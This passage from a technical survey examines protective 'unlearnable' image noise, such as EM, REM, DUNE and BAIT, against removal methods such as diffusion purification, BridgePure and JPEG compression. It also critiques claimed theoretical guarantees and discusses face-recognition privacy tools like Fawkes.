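The diffusion model used to clean CIFAR-10 had been trained on CIFAR-10, including the clean originals of the images it was cleaning, which a real trainer would not have. To test whether this affected the results, Dolatabadi and colleagues split the data, trained the diffusion model on one part and cleaned the other, and found that it did not.

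They then used diffusion models trained on different pictures. For EM-protected CIFAR-10, a model trained on CIFAR-100 gave 87.81%, and one trained on only ten classes of ImageNet gave 83.78%. A public model trained on all of ImageNet, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, gave 90.17%, almost as good as the matching model. On CIFAR-100 it beat the matching model, with 67.09% against 65.73%. Only a diffusion model trained on protected images did badly (64.03%), and in practice protectors would have to protect most of the pictures on the web to cause this.

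The method also worked in a face-recognition test with 10,572 people, 50 of whom had protected their photos with class-wise noise at a budget of 16/255. A diffusion model trained on another collection of faces restored recognition of those 50 people for three of the four types of noise, including EM and REM. It did not do so for the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues, which left visible patches on the photos.

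### Does the theorem rule out protection?

Dolatabadi and colleagues go further and say that protecting data with imperceptible noise "is not possible". They rest this on a theorem about how far a cleaned image can be from the original. Let d be the number of colour values in the image, δ the protective noise, β the amount of random noise added at step t*, and Δ the average squared error that AVATAR causes on an unprotected image. Suppose that, for some positive constant μ,

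2 log( (2‖δ‖² + 4d) / (μΔ) ) ≤ t*β ≤ μΔ / (4d)

Then the average squared error of the cleaned image is at most 2(μ + 1)Δ.

The condition can hold only if its left side is no larger than its right. With u = μΔ/d and the protective noise left out, which makes the condition easiest to meet, this becomes 2 log(4/u) ≤ u/4, so u must be at least about 2.8. The error bound, 2μΔ + 2Δ, is then more than 5.6d. But these diffusion models scale colour values between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two images is at most 2² = 4 per value, or 4d in total. The theorem's bound, as printed, is therefore always larger than the largest possible error.

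The appendix repeats the condition unchanged, and the proof shows why it is loose. The proof compares cleaning the protected image with cleaning the original, using separate random noise for each, which produces the 4d in the condition. Protective noise at 8/255 adds at most 0.008d to that. The size of the protection therefore hardly affects the formula, so the formula also gives little support to the paper's claim that stronger protection needs more cleaning.

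Even a much tighter bound would not prove that protection is impossible. A protected image is already within 8 levels of its original, yet a network learns almost nothing from it. When Dolatabadi and colleagues put clean CIFAR-10 images through 100 steps, the typical error was about 19 levels (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.5 decibels). So cleaning can leave an image further from the original than the protective noise did and still make it useful for training. Its usefulness depends on whether the remaining error predicts the label, and the theorem does not deal with labels.

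The case against protection therefore rests on the experimental evidence, which is strong for small images but weaker for REM noise on ImageNet, where cleaning recovers less than half of the lost accuracy. Compression also worked poorly on that combination. In a further test on CIFAR-10, AVATAR did worse as the noise budget rose from 4/255 to 32/255. None of the seven noises was designed to resist a diffusion model, and Dolatabadi and colleagues knew of no noise that was.

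### Learning the removal from examples

AVATAR needs a diffusion model trained on a great many similar pictures. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) instead requires access to the protection tool. Some of these tools are publicly available, such as Glaze, which alters pictures of artworks to stop models from imitating the artist's style. A trainer can run a few unprotected pictures of the same kind as the protected ones through the tool to get pairs of images from before and after protection.

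The trainer uses the pairs to train a diffusion bridge model. A bridge model learns a path from one given picture to another, here from the protected version to the original, whereas an ordinary diffusion model starts from random noise. The trainer then runs the model on protected images whose originals were not in the training pairs. With few pairs the model may just memorize them, so the method can add some Gaussian noise to the protected images first.

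With 500 pairs, BridgePure raised accuracy on EM-protected CIFAR-10 from 23.79% to 93.64%, close to the 94.01% reached with clean data. AVATAR reached 88.46% and adversarial training 83.86%. BridgePure needed more pairs against REM noise. With 500 pairs it reached 84.34%, below AVATAR's 89.66%, but with 1,000 it reached 92.69%. On REM-protected CIFAR-100, it needed 4,000 pairs to reach 72.95%, compared with 65.36% for AVATAR and 74.27% for clean data.

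These results depend on the tool treating the trainer's pictures the same way as everyone else's. A service that computed its noise differently for each customer would presumably reveal less, though it would need more computation. The trainer also needs unprotected pictures that resemble the protected ones. Wang and colleagues suggest photos other people took at a party, or pictures the owner posted before starting to use protection.

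### Newer noises and what they were tested on

In *ARMOR*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to make EM noise survive data augmentation. They found that DeepAA, an automatic method for choosing augmentations, raised the accuracy of a wide ResNet trained on EM-protected CIFAR-10 from 21.38% to 66.14%. They say they are the first to reveal this kind of threat, although Huang and colleagues had already tested augmentations in 2021.

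ARMOR computes the noise on augmented images. For each class, it picks the alteration, such as a rotation or a change of contrast, that least changes the surrogate's gradients. The surrogate also has an added module that relates distant parts of the image. Without DeepAA or similar augmentation, ARMOR reduces a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 12.85%, compared with 25.08% for EM noise. Gong and colleagues report that, with augmentation, accuracy is as much as 60% lower than with rival noises.

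They list five augmentation methods and adversarial training as their tests. One of the five is a variant of JPEG compression, but it raised the accuracy of models trained on EM-protected data only to 31.17%, far less than the JPEG setting of Liu and colleagues. The list does not include grayscale or diffusion models. Such gaps are common. In the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, which Huang and Ma of the 2021 paper co-wrote, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that researchers still test most protections mainly against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all.

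Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test their noise, DUNE, much more widely in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*. DUNE has two parts, each of which compensates for a weakness of the other. The first is fine-grained noise with a budget of 8/255, which pushes each image towards a wrong class and survives grayscale. The second is a colour shift that adds one fixed amount to all the red values in a class, another to the green and a third to the blue. JPEG largely preserves this shift because it is uniform across each image. The surrogate is an ensemble of five snapshots of a ResNet-18, taken at different points in its training.

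Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also include ECLIPSE, another countermeasure that purifies images with a diffusion model, and COIN, which applies random distortions. Orthogonal projection removes the patterns that a linear classifier relies on.

| Countermeasure | EM noise | REM noise | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.26% | 25.81% | 13.26% |
| Adversarial training | 69.72% | 59.12% | 24.96% |
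| UEraser | 82.08% | 43.34% | 19.55% |
| Orthogonal projection | 64.37% | 30.18% | 12.81% |
| Grayscale | 89.09% | 66.16% | 10.18% |
| JPEG | 78.91% | 80.99% | 28.88% |
| ECLIPSE | 82.07% | 82.05% | 57.49% |
| COIN | 19.49% | 32.07% | 19.21% |
| AVATAR | 82.15% | 87.16% | 26.73% |

The table also shows that UEraser, which works well on EM noise, recovers much less from REM noise. UEraser did better on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, reaching 51.64% on REM-protected images and 49.22% on DUNE-protected ones. No other listed countermeasure exceeded 15% on the DUNE-protected images.

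DUNE outperforms the older noises partly because its colour shift can exceed 8/255. The search for the shift applies a penalty only when the signal-to-noise ratio falls below 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 25.5 levels, or when two other measures of visual similarity get too poor. Noise that changed every value by 8 levels would have a ratio of about 30 decibels. EM and REM noise might also do better if they were allowed changes as large as DUNE's.

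The colour shift has a simple weakness too, since it adds the same amount to every pixel of a channel. Wang and colleagues first tried masking it with random colour shifts and random noise, and accuracy stayed below 30%. But when they normalized each image's colour channels separately, which removes a constant shift, and then applied JPEG, the ResNet-18 reached 67.97%. With EM noise, the same treatment gave 79.51%. DUNE still protects better, but most of its advantage over EM noise disappears once the trainer knows to look for a colour shift. Wang and colleagues did not test DUNE against BridgePure, which could learn both parts of the noise from examples.

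## Whether such noise can protect anyone's data

The protector cannot change the noise in a picture after posting it online, but the trainer can wait for new countermeasures and apply them to pictures collected years earlier. A single later breakthrough therefore exposes every picture the trainer already has. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue on these grounds that noise cannot keep people safe from face recognition, however well it is designed.

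### A game in which the trainer moves last

The argument takes the form of a security game, a formal description of who moves when and what counts as winning. In the usual, static version, the protector adds noise to labelled pictures, the trainer trains a model on them, and the model classifies an unaltered picture. The protector wins if the model misclassifies it and the noise was small. Tests that report clean test accuracy follow this version.

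The dynamic version runs in rounds. In each round the protector publishes new pictures, perhaps with better noise, and the trainer may use everything collected so far. If the trainer finds a method in round 10 that defeats the noise of the first five rounds, they can train on the pictures from those rounds alone. Better noise in round 11 doesn't help, because a model trained on photos of someone aged 20 can still recognise them at 30. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race.

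Fawkes, which has been downloaded over 500,000 times, and LowKey are public tools that alter a photo so that known face-recognition networks extract misleading features from it. A test of both tools used over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. Each run protected all of one person's training photos, and a fixed network turned every photo into a list of features. The system then labeled each new photo with the name of the person in the training photo with the most similar features. With a standard network called WebFace, the error rate was 55–77% for protected people and 8% for everyone else.

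In the first test, the trainer could run the tools. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran photos of half the celebrities through them and fine-tuned WebFace on both the original and altered photos. The model's error rate for other people who used the tools then fell to its rate for the average person. BridgePure later exploited the same kind of access. A separate network learned to detect protected photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so using a tool can also draw attention to the user.

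In the second test, the trainer knew nothing about the tools and switched to a newer network. As Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say, Fawkes, released in July 2020, fails against MagFace, a face-recognition model from March 2021. But this is weak evidence that waiting for newer networks defeats the tools, because the July 2020 version (0.3) also failed against older networks and worked only on WebFace, the one it was built to fool. Version 1.0 worked on several older networks and failed on MagFace, but it came out in April 2021, a month after MagFace. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, that the team had tuned for faces and that had an error rate of 16%. CLIP and LowKey both date from January 2021.

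In a side experiment that tests the effect of time more directly, the team computed adversarial examples on four networks available in 2015 and tested later networks on them. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of them correctly. One from October 2020 classified 57% correctly, still 26 points below its 83% accuracy on unaltered images. However, the experiment altered images used for testing, not training.

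The evidence that old pictures undo new protection is stronger. Version 1.0 alone fooled one network every time, but the network's error rate fell to 6% for a person who had protected half their photos with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0. Even one unprotected photo online greatly weakened the protection. Most people already have such photos online, and a trainer could use only pictures that predate the first tools.

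Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that no poisoning strategy can protect users, but they did not test EM noise. Their argument still applies to it, because Huang and colleagues also assume that the protector acts once, before release. Someone who used EM noise in 2021 could not update the released pictures when grayscale conversion, AVATAR and BridgePure turned out to remove it. EM noise may be worse suited to this kind of face search, because it works by giving a network something easy to learn during training, and here the network has finished training before it sees the protected photos.

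The argument shows that the protector's noise has to withstand all future methods, because the trainer needs only one that works. It does not prove that a countermeasure exists for every noise. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that adding a secret random component to each user's noise might stop trainers from learning from the tool. They say designing such noise is an open problem, and the noise would not stop a trainer who waits for a new method.

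They favour laws that restrict face recognition, and warn that people who would otherwise have kept their photos offline may post them because they trust the noise. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a 2023 commentary in ICLR Blogposts, agrees about the law but notes that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept such a final verdict. The commentary argues for a technical stopgap because legislation is slow and differs between countries. That seems reasonable for pictures whose value fades within a few years, but it is a poor fit for faces, which stay recognisable for decades.

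### Spoiling the model or withholding the data

People who add noise to their pictures may want to ruin the trainer's model, so that scraping is not worthwhile, or only to keep their own pictures from contributing to it. EM noise ruins a model only if nearly all the training data carry it, which no individual can arrange. The second aim is more realistic, and researchers can test it by comparing a model trained on a mixture of clean and protected images with one trained on the same clean images alone.

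Huang et al. and Fu et al. both did this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The table shows their results with 80% of the images protected. The REM noise is the version made for a training radius of 4/255.

| Training method | Noise | Clean fifth alone | Clean fifth plus protected images | All images clean | All images protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | EM | 84.30% | 86.85% | 94.95% | 19.93% |
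| Adversarial, radius 2/255 | EM | 83.37% | 91.14% | 92.37% | 71.43% |
| Adversarial, radius 2/255 | REM | 83.37% | 82.98% | 92.37% | 30.69% |
| Adversarial, radius 4/255 | EM | 79.41% | 89.10% | 89.51% | 88.62% |
| Adversarial, radius 4/255 | REM | 79.41% | 88.09% | 89.51% | 48.16% |

Huang and colleagues conclude from the first row, and from similar results at other percentages, that protected images do not contribute to training. This is nearly true for ordinary training. The protected images added 2.55 points, while their clean versions would have added 10.65, so the noise removed about three quarters of the gain.

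The conclusion no longer holds under adversarial training with a radius of 4/255. Adding REM-protected images to the clean fifth of the data raised accuracy by 8.68 points out of a possible 10.10, even though the same noise nearly halves accuracy when every image carries it. This is probably because the clean images teach the network real features, after which it can also use the protected images. At the smaller radius of 2/255, REM noise did keep the network from benefiting from the protected images, and training on the mixture gave slightly lower accuracy than training on the clean fifth alone.

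Tests on fully protected datasets therefore overstate how well REM noise protects an individual. Adversarial training on a mix of clean and REM-protected images reaches 88.09% accuracy, about four points more than Huang and colleagues got from ordinary training on a clean fifth of the data. The two setups differ somewhat, but a trainer with such a mix has good reason to keep the protected images.

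### One person among thousands

The noise seems more likely to protect data when one person owns an entire class, as with photos of their own face. Huang and colleagues added it to every picture of a bird in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. The trained network failed to recognise birds and did about as well as before on the other classes.

They then tried this on faces, choosing 50 people to protect out of the 10,575 in the WebFace photo collection. They computed the noise on photos of 100 other people from a second collection, since a real user would not have the trainer's data. After the noise was added to their photos, a network trained on WebFace recognised the 50 protected people in 16% of new photos, compared with 86% for the rest.

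This network classified faces by choosing a name from a fixed list. Face verification instead compares the features of two photos to decide whether they show the same person. The trained network still did this well for the 50 protected people, though less well than for others. The photos of the remaining 10,525 people were enough for it to learn what distinguishes one face from another. The noise defeated verification only when all 10,575 people used it, which lowered the area under the curve (1 for a perfect system, 0.5 for guessing) from 0.9975 to 0.5321.

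The verification result matters more for the CCTV case that Erfani described. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that large face-recognition systems usually compare features, because they have no fixed list of names. The 16% is therefore a real success, but against a kind of system that someone protecting their data is less likely to encounter.

### What a network learns from protected images

Low test accuracy also does not prove that a network has learned nothing. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained the last layer of networks trained on data with several kinds of protective noise, and found that the networks had still learned useful features, especially in the first epochs. Even with class-wise random noise, which cut accuracy to 10.03%, retraining the last layer yielded 66.79%. They argue that this should concern owners who care about privacy, since a model with poor accuracy may still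 contain information about their pictures.

REM noise does about as well on this test as EM noise. The retrained network reached 41.02% accuracy, about five percentage points higher than a network with random weights.

Class-wise EM noise has a different weakness, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues exploit with orthogonal projection. Because every image in a class carries the same pattern, a linear classifier trained on the protected images learns weights that resemble the patterns. The trainer then removes those directions from each image x:

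x′ = x − QQᵀx

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the classifier's weights. With ten classes, projecting them out removes at most ten of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The projection raised accuracy from 14.49% to 89.98% with class-wise EM noise, the more convenient version, which is close to the 90.16% it gives on clean data. It reached only 65.17% with sample-wise EM noise and did nothing against REM noise.

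Even sample-wise noise protects only against the task it was made for, as Ye and colleagues found with segmentation (dividing a picture into regions). *UnSeg* (2024) introduced a noise generator for segmentation. But the same pictures can be used for many tasks, and someone protecting them cannot know which one a trainer has in mind.

### Pretrained networks and BAIT

EM noise loses much of its effect when the trainer starts from a pretrained network. Li and colleagues found that REM noise protected data even less. With it, a pretrained ResNet-18 still reached 74.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a pretrained ResNet-50 was almost unaffected, reaching 85.06% against 86.48% on clean data. As they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy on protected data fell steadily, which supports their view that existing features let a network bypass the shortcut. Computing EM noise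 on a pretrained surrogate hardly helped, lowering the ResNet-18's accuracy only from 61.82% to 59.84%.

Their remedy, published in March 2026, is BAIT, short for "Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets". Its noise has to override what the picture shows:

choose δ to minimize the average of L( f_θ(xⁱ + δʲ), yʲ ), where θ minimizes the average of L( f_θ(xⁱ + δⁱ), yⁱ )

Here xⁱ is an image of class i, δⁱ is the noise pattern for that class, and j is a different class. The second part simulates a trainer fitting images with their own class's noise to their correct labels. The first part adjusts the noise so that the surrogate classifies a picture of a cat with the truck pattern as a truck. A pattern that can do this is a stronger signal than the cat, even for a network that already has good features for cats. The wrong classes get harder as the computation proceeds, from the one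 the surrogate most easily confuses with the true class to the least similar one.

With noise limited to the usual 8/255, BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%, compared with 84.10% after training on clean data. It also worked on networks trained from scratch, which reached 10.18%. BAIT noise computed on CIFAR-10 reduced a pretrained network's accuracy on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet to 24.22%, compared with 51.98% for EM noise.

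BAIT is a large improvement, but the tests may overstate it. The 84.10% accuracy on clean data is about ten points below what a ResNet-18 reaches from scratch, so this trainer was not getting much out of the pretrained network. Better tuning might also extract more from protected images. JPEG compression at quality 10 brought accuracy back to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean images with the same compression. Li and colleagues object that such compression leaves obvious flaws in the pictures, but those flaws don't matter to a trainer who wants an accurate model. BAIT also uses class-wise patterns, which makes orthogonal projection an obvious countermeasure to try. Li and colleagues leave segmentation to future work.

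### Attempts at a guarantee

A proof that covered every possible trainer would answer the objection about future methods. Two papers have "provably" in their titles, but both prove something much narrower.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, set an upper limit on the clean test accuracy of certain networks. They train a surrogate on the protected data, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to all its weights, measure the accuracy and repeat this 1,000 times. They then take the accuracy at the percentile

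q̄ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose someone shifts the surrogate's weights by any amount up to a total length of η and then adds Gaussian noise of the same size. According to their theorem, the resulting network is no more accurate than this limit, with probability at least q. With q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1.0, the percentile is about 99.4.

The theorem does not depend on the noise budget for the pixels, so a protector can compute the limit for any protected dataset. Wang and colleagues also designed noise to lower this limit, by computing EM noise while randomly disturbing the surrogate's weights. This noise gives a limit of 13.72% for CIFAR-10, compared with 15.17% when they disturb the weights only while training the surrogate. They used class-wise noise in all their experiments because surrogates trained with sample-wise noise did not converge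 well.

However, the theorem covers weights drawn at random, whereas a trainer finds weights by training. Most random changes to a network make it worse, so a low limit for random draws does not rule out a much better network nearby. In the paper's own results, the limit for a surrogate trained with ordinary EM noise is 9.02% for shifts of up to 1.0. Fine-tuning the same surrogate on clean images produced weights within a distance of 2.0 that reached nearly 60%.

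Wang and colleagues reply that their guarantee covers separate training runs on the protected data because the resulting weights differ by about 0.01 each. But over 11 million weights, these differences add up to a distance of about 33, far more than the permitted shift of 1.0. That distance is also far less than that of a typical random draw, which is about 830 even at their smaller setting of σ = 0.25, so a trained network is not a typical member of the set that the theorem describes.

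Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. When they fine-tuned the surrogate for their own noise in the same way, accuracy rose only from 10.68% to 12.98%. In a separate test with ordinary EM noise, 5–10% of the clean training images raised a network's accuracy from about 10% to nearly 80%. Some of that recovery must come from the clean images, since training from scratch on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 gives 84.30% accuracy.

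In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. It is above zero when the same image could belong to more than one class. They estimate it by predicting each image's class from the classes of the other images, giving more weight to similar ones. They then alter every image in steps, within the noise budget, to raise the estimate. They prove that, for any budget, the estimated Bayes error ends up at least as high as before if the steps are small enough.

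That leaves two gaps, the first between the estimate and the true Bayes error. The bound on the difference contains the term 1/(√n · σ^(d/2)), where n is the number of images, d the number of colour values and σ the width of the similarity function. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so the term is enormous when σ = 0.5. When σ is near 1 or above, another term, proportional to σ², is no longer small.

A second, more basic gap is that the Bayes error of the protected data limits accuracy on that data, while the trainer wants to classify ordinary pictures. Suppose the noise moves pictures of cats and dogs towards the boundary between them until they nearly meet. The altered pictures are harder to tell apart, but a classifier that finds the boundary will still sort the originals correctly.

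In practice the noise lowers clean accuracy even when protected images are mixed with clean ones, where EM noise fails. With half of CIFAR-10 protected, training on all the images gave 69.68% accuracy, compared with 91.16% for the clean half alone and 92.51% when the protected half carried an earlier noise. A trainer who could detect the protected images would discard them and return to 91.16%. That would be a success for a protector who only wants their own pictures left out.
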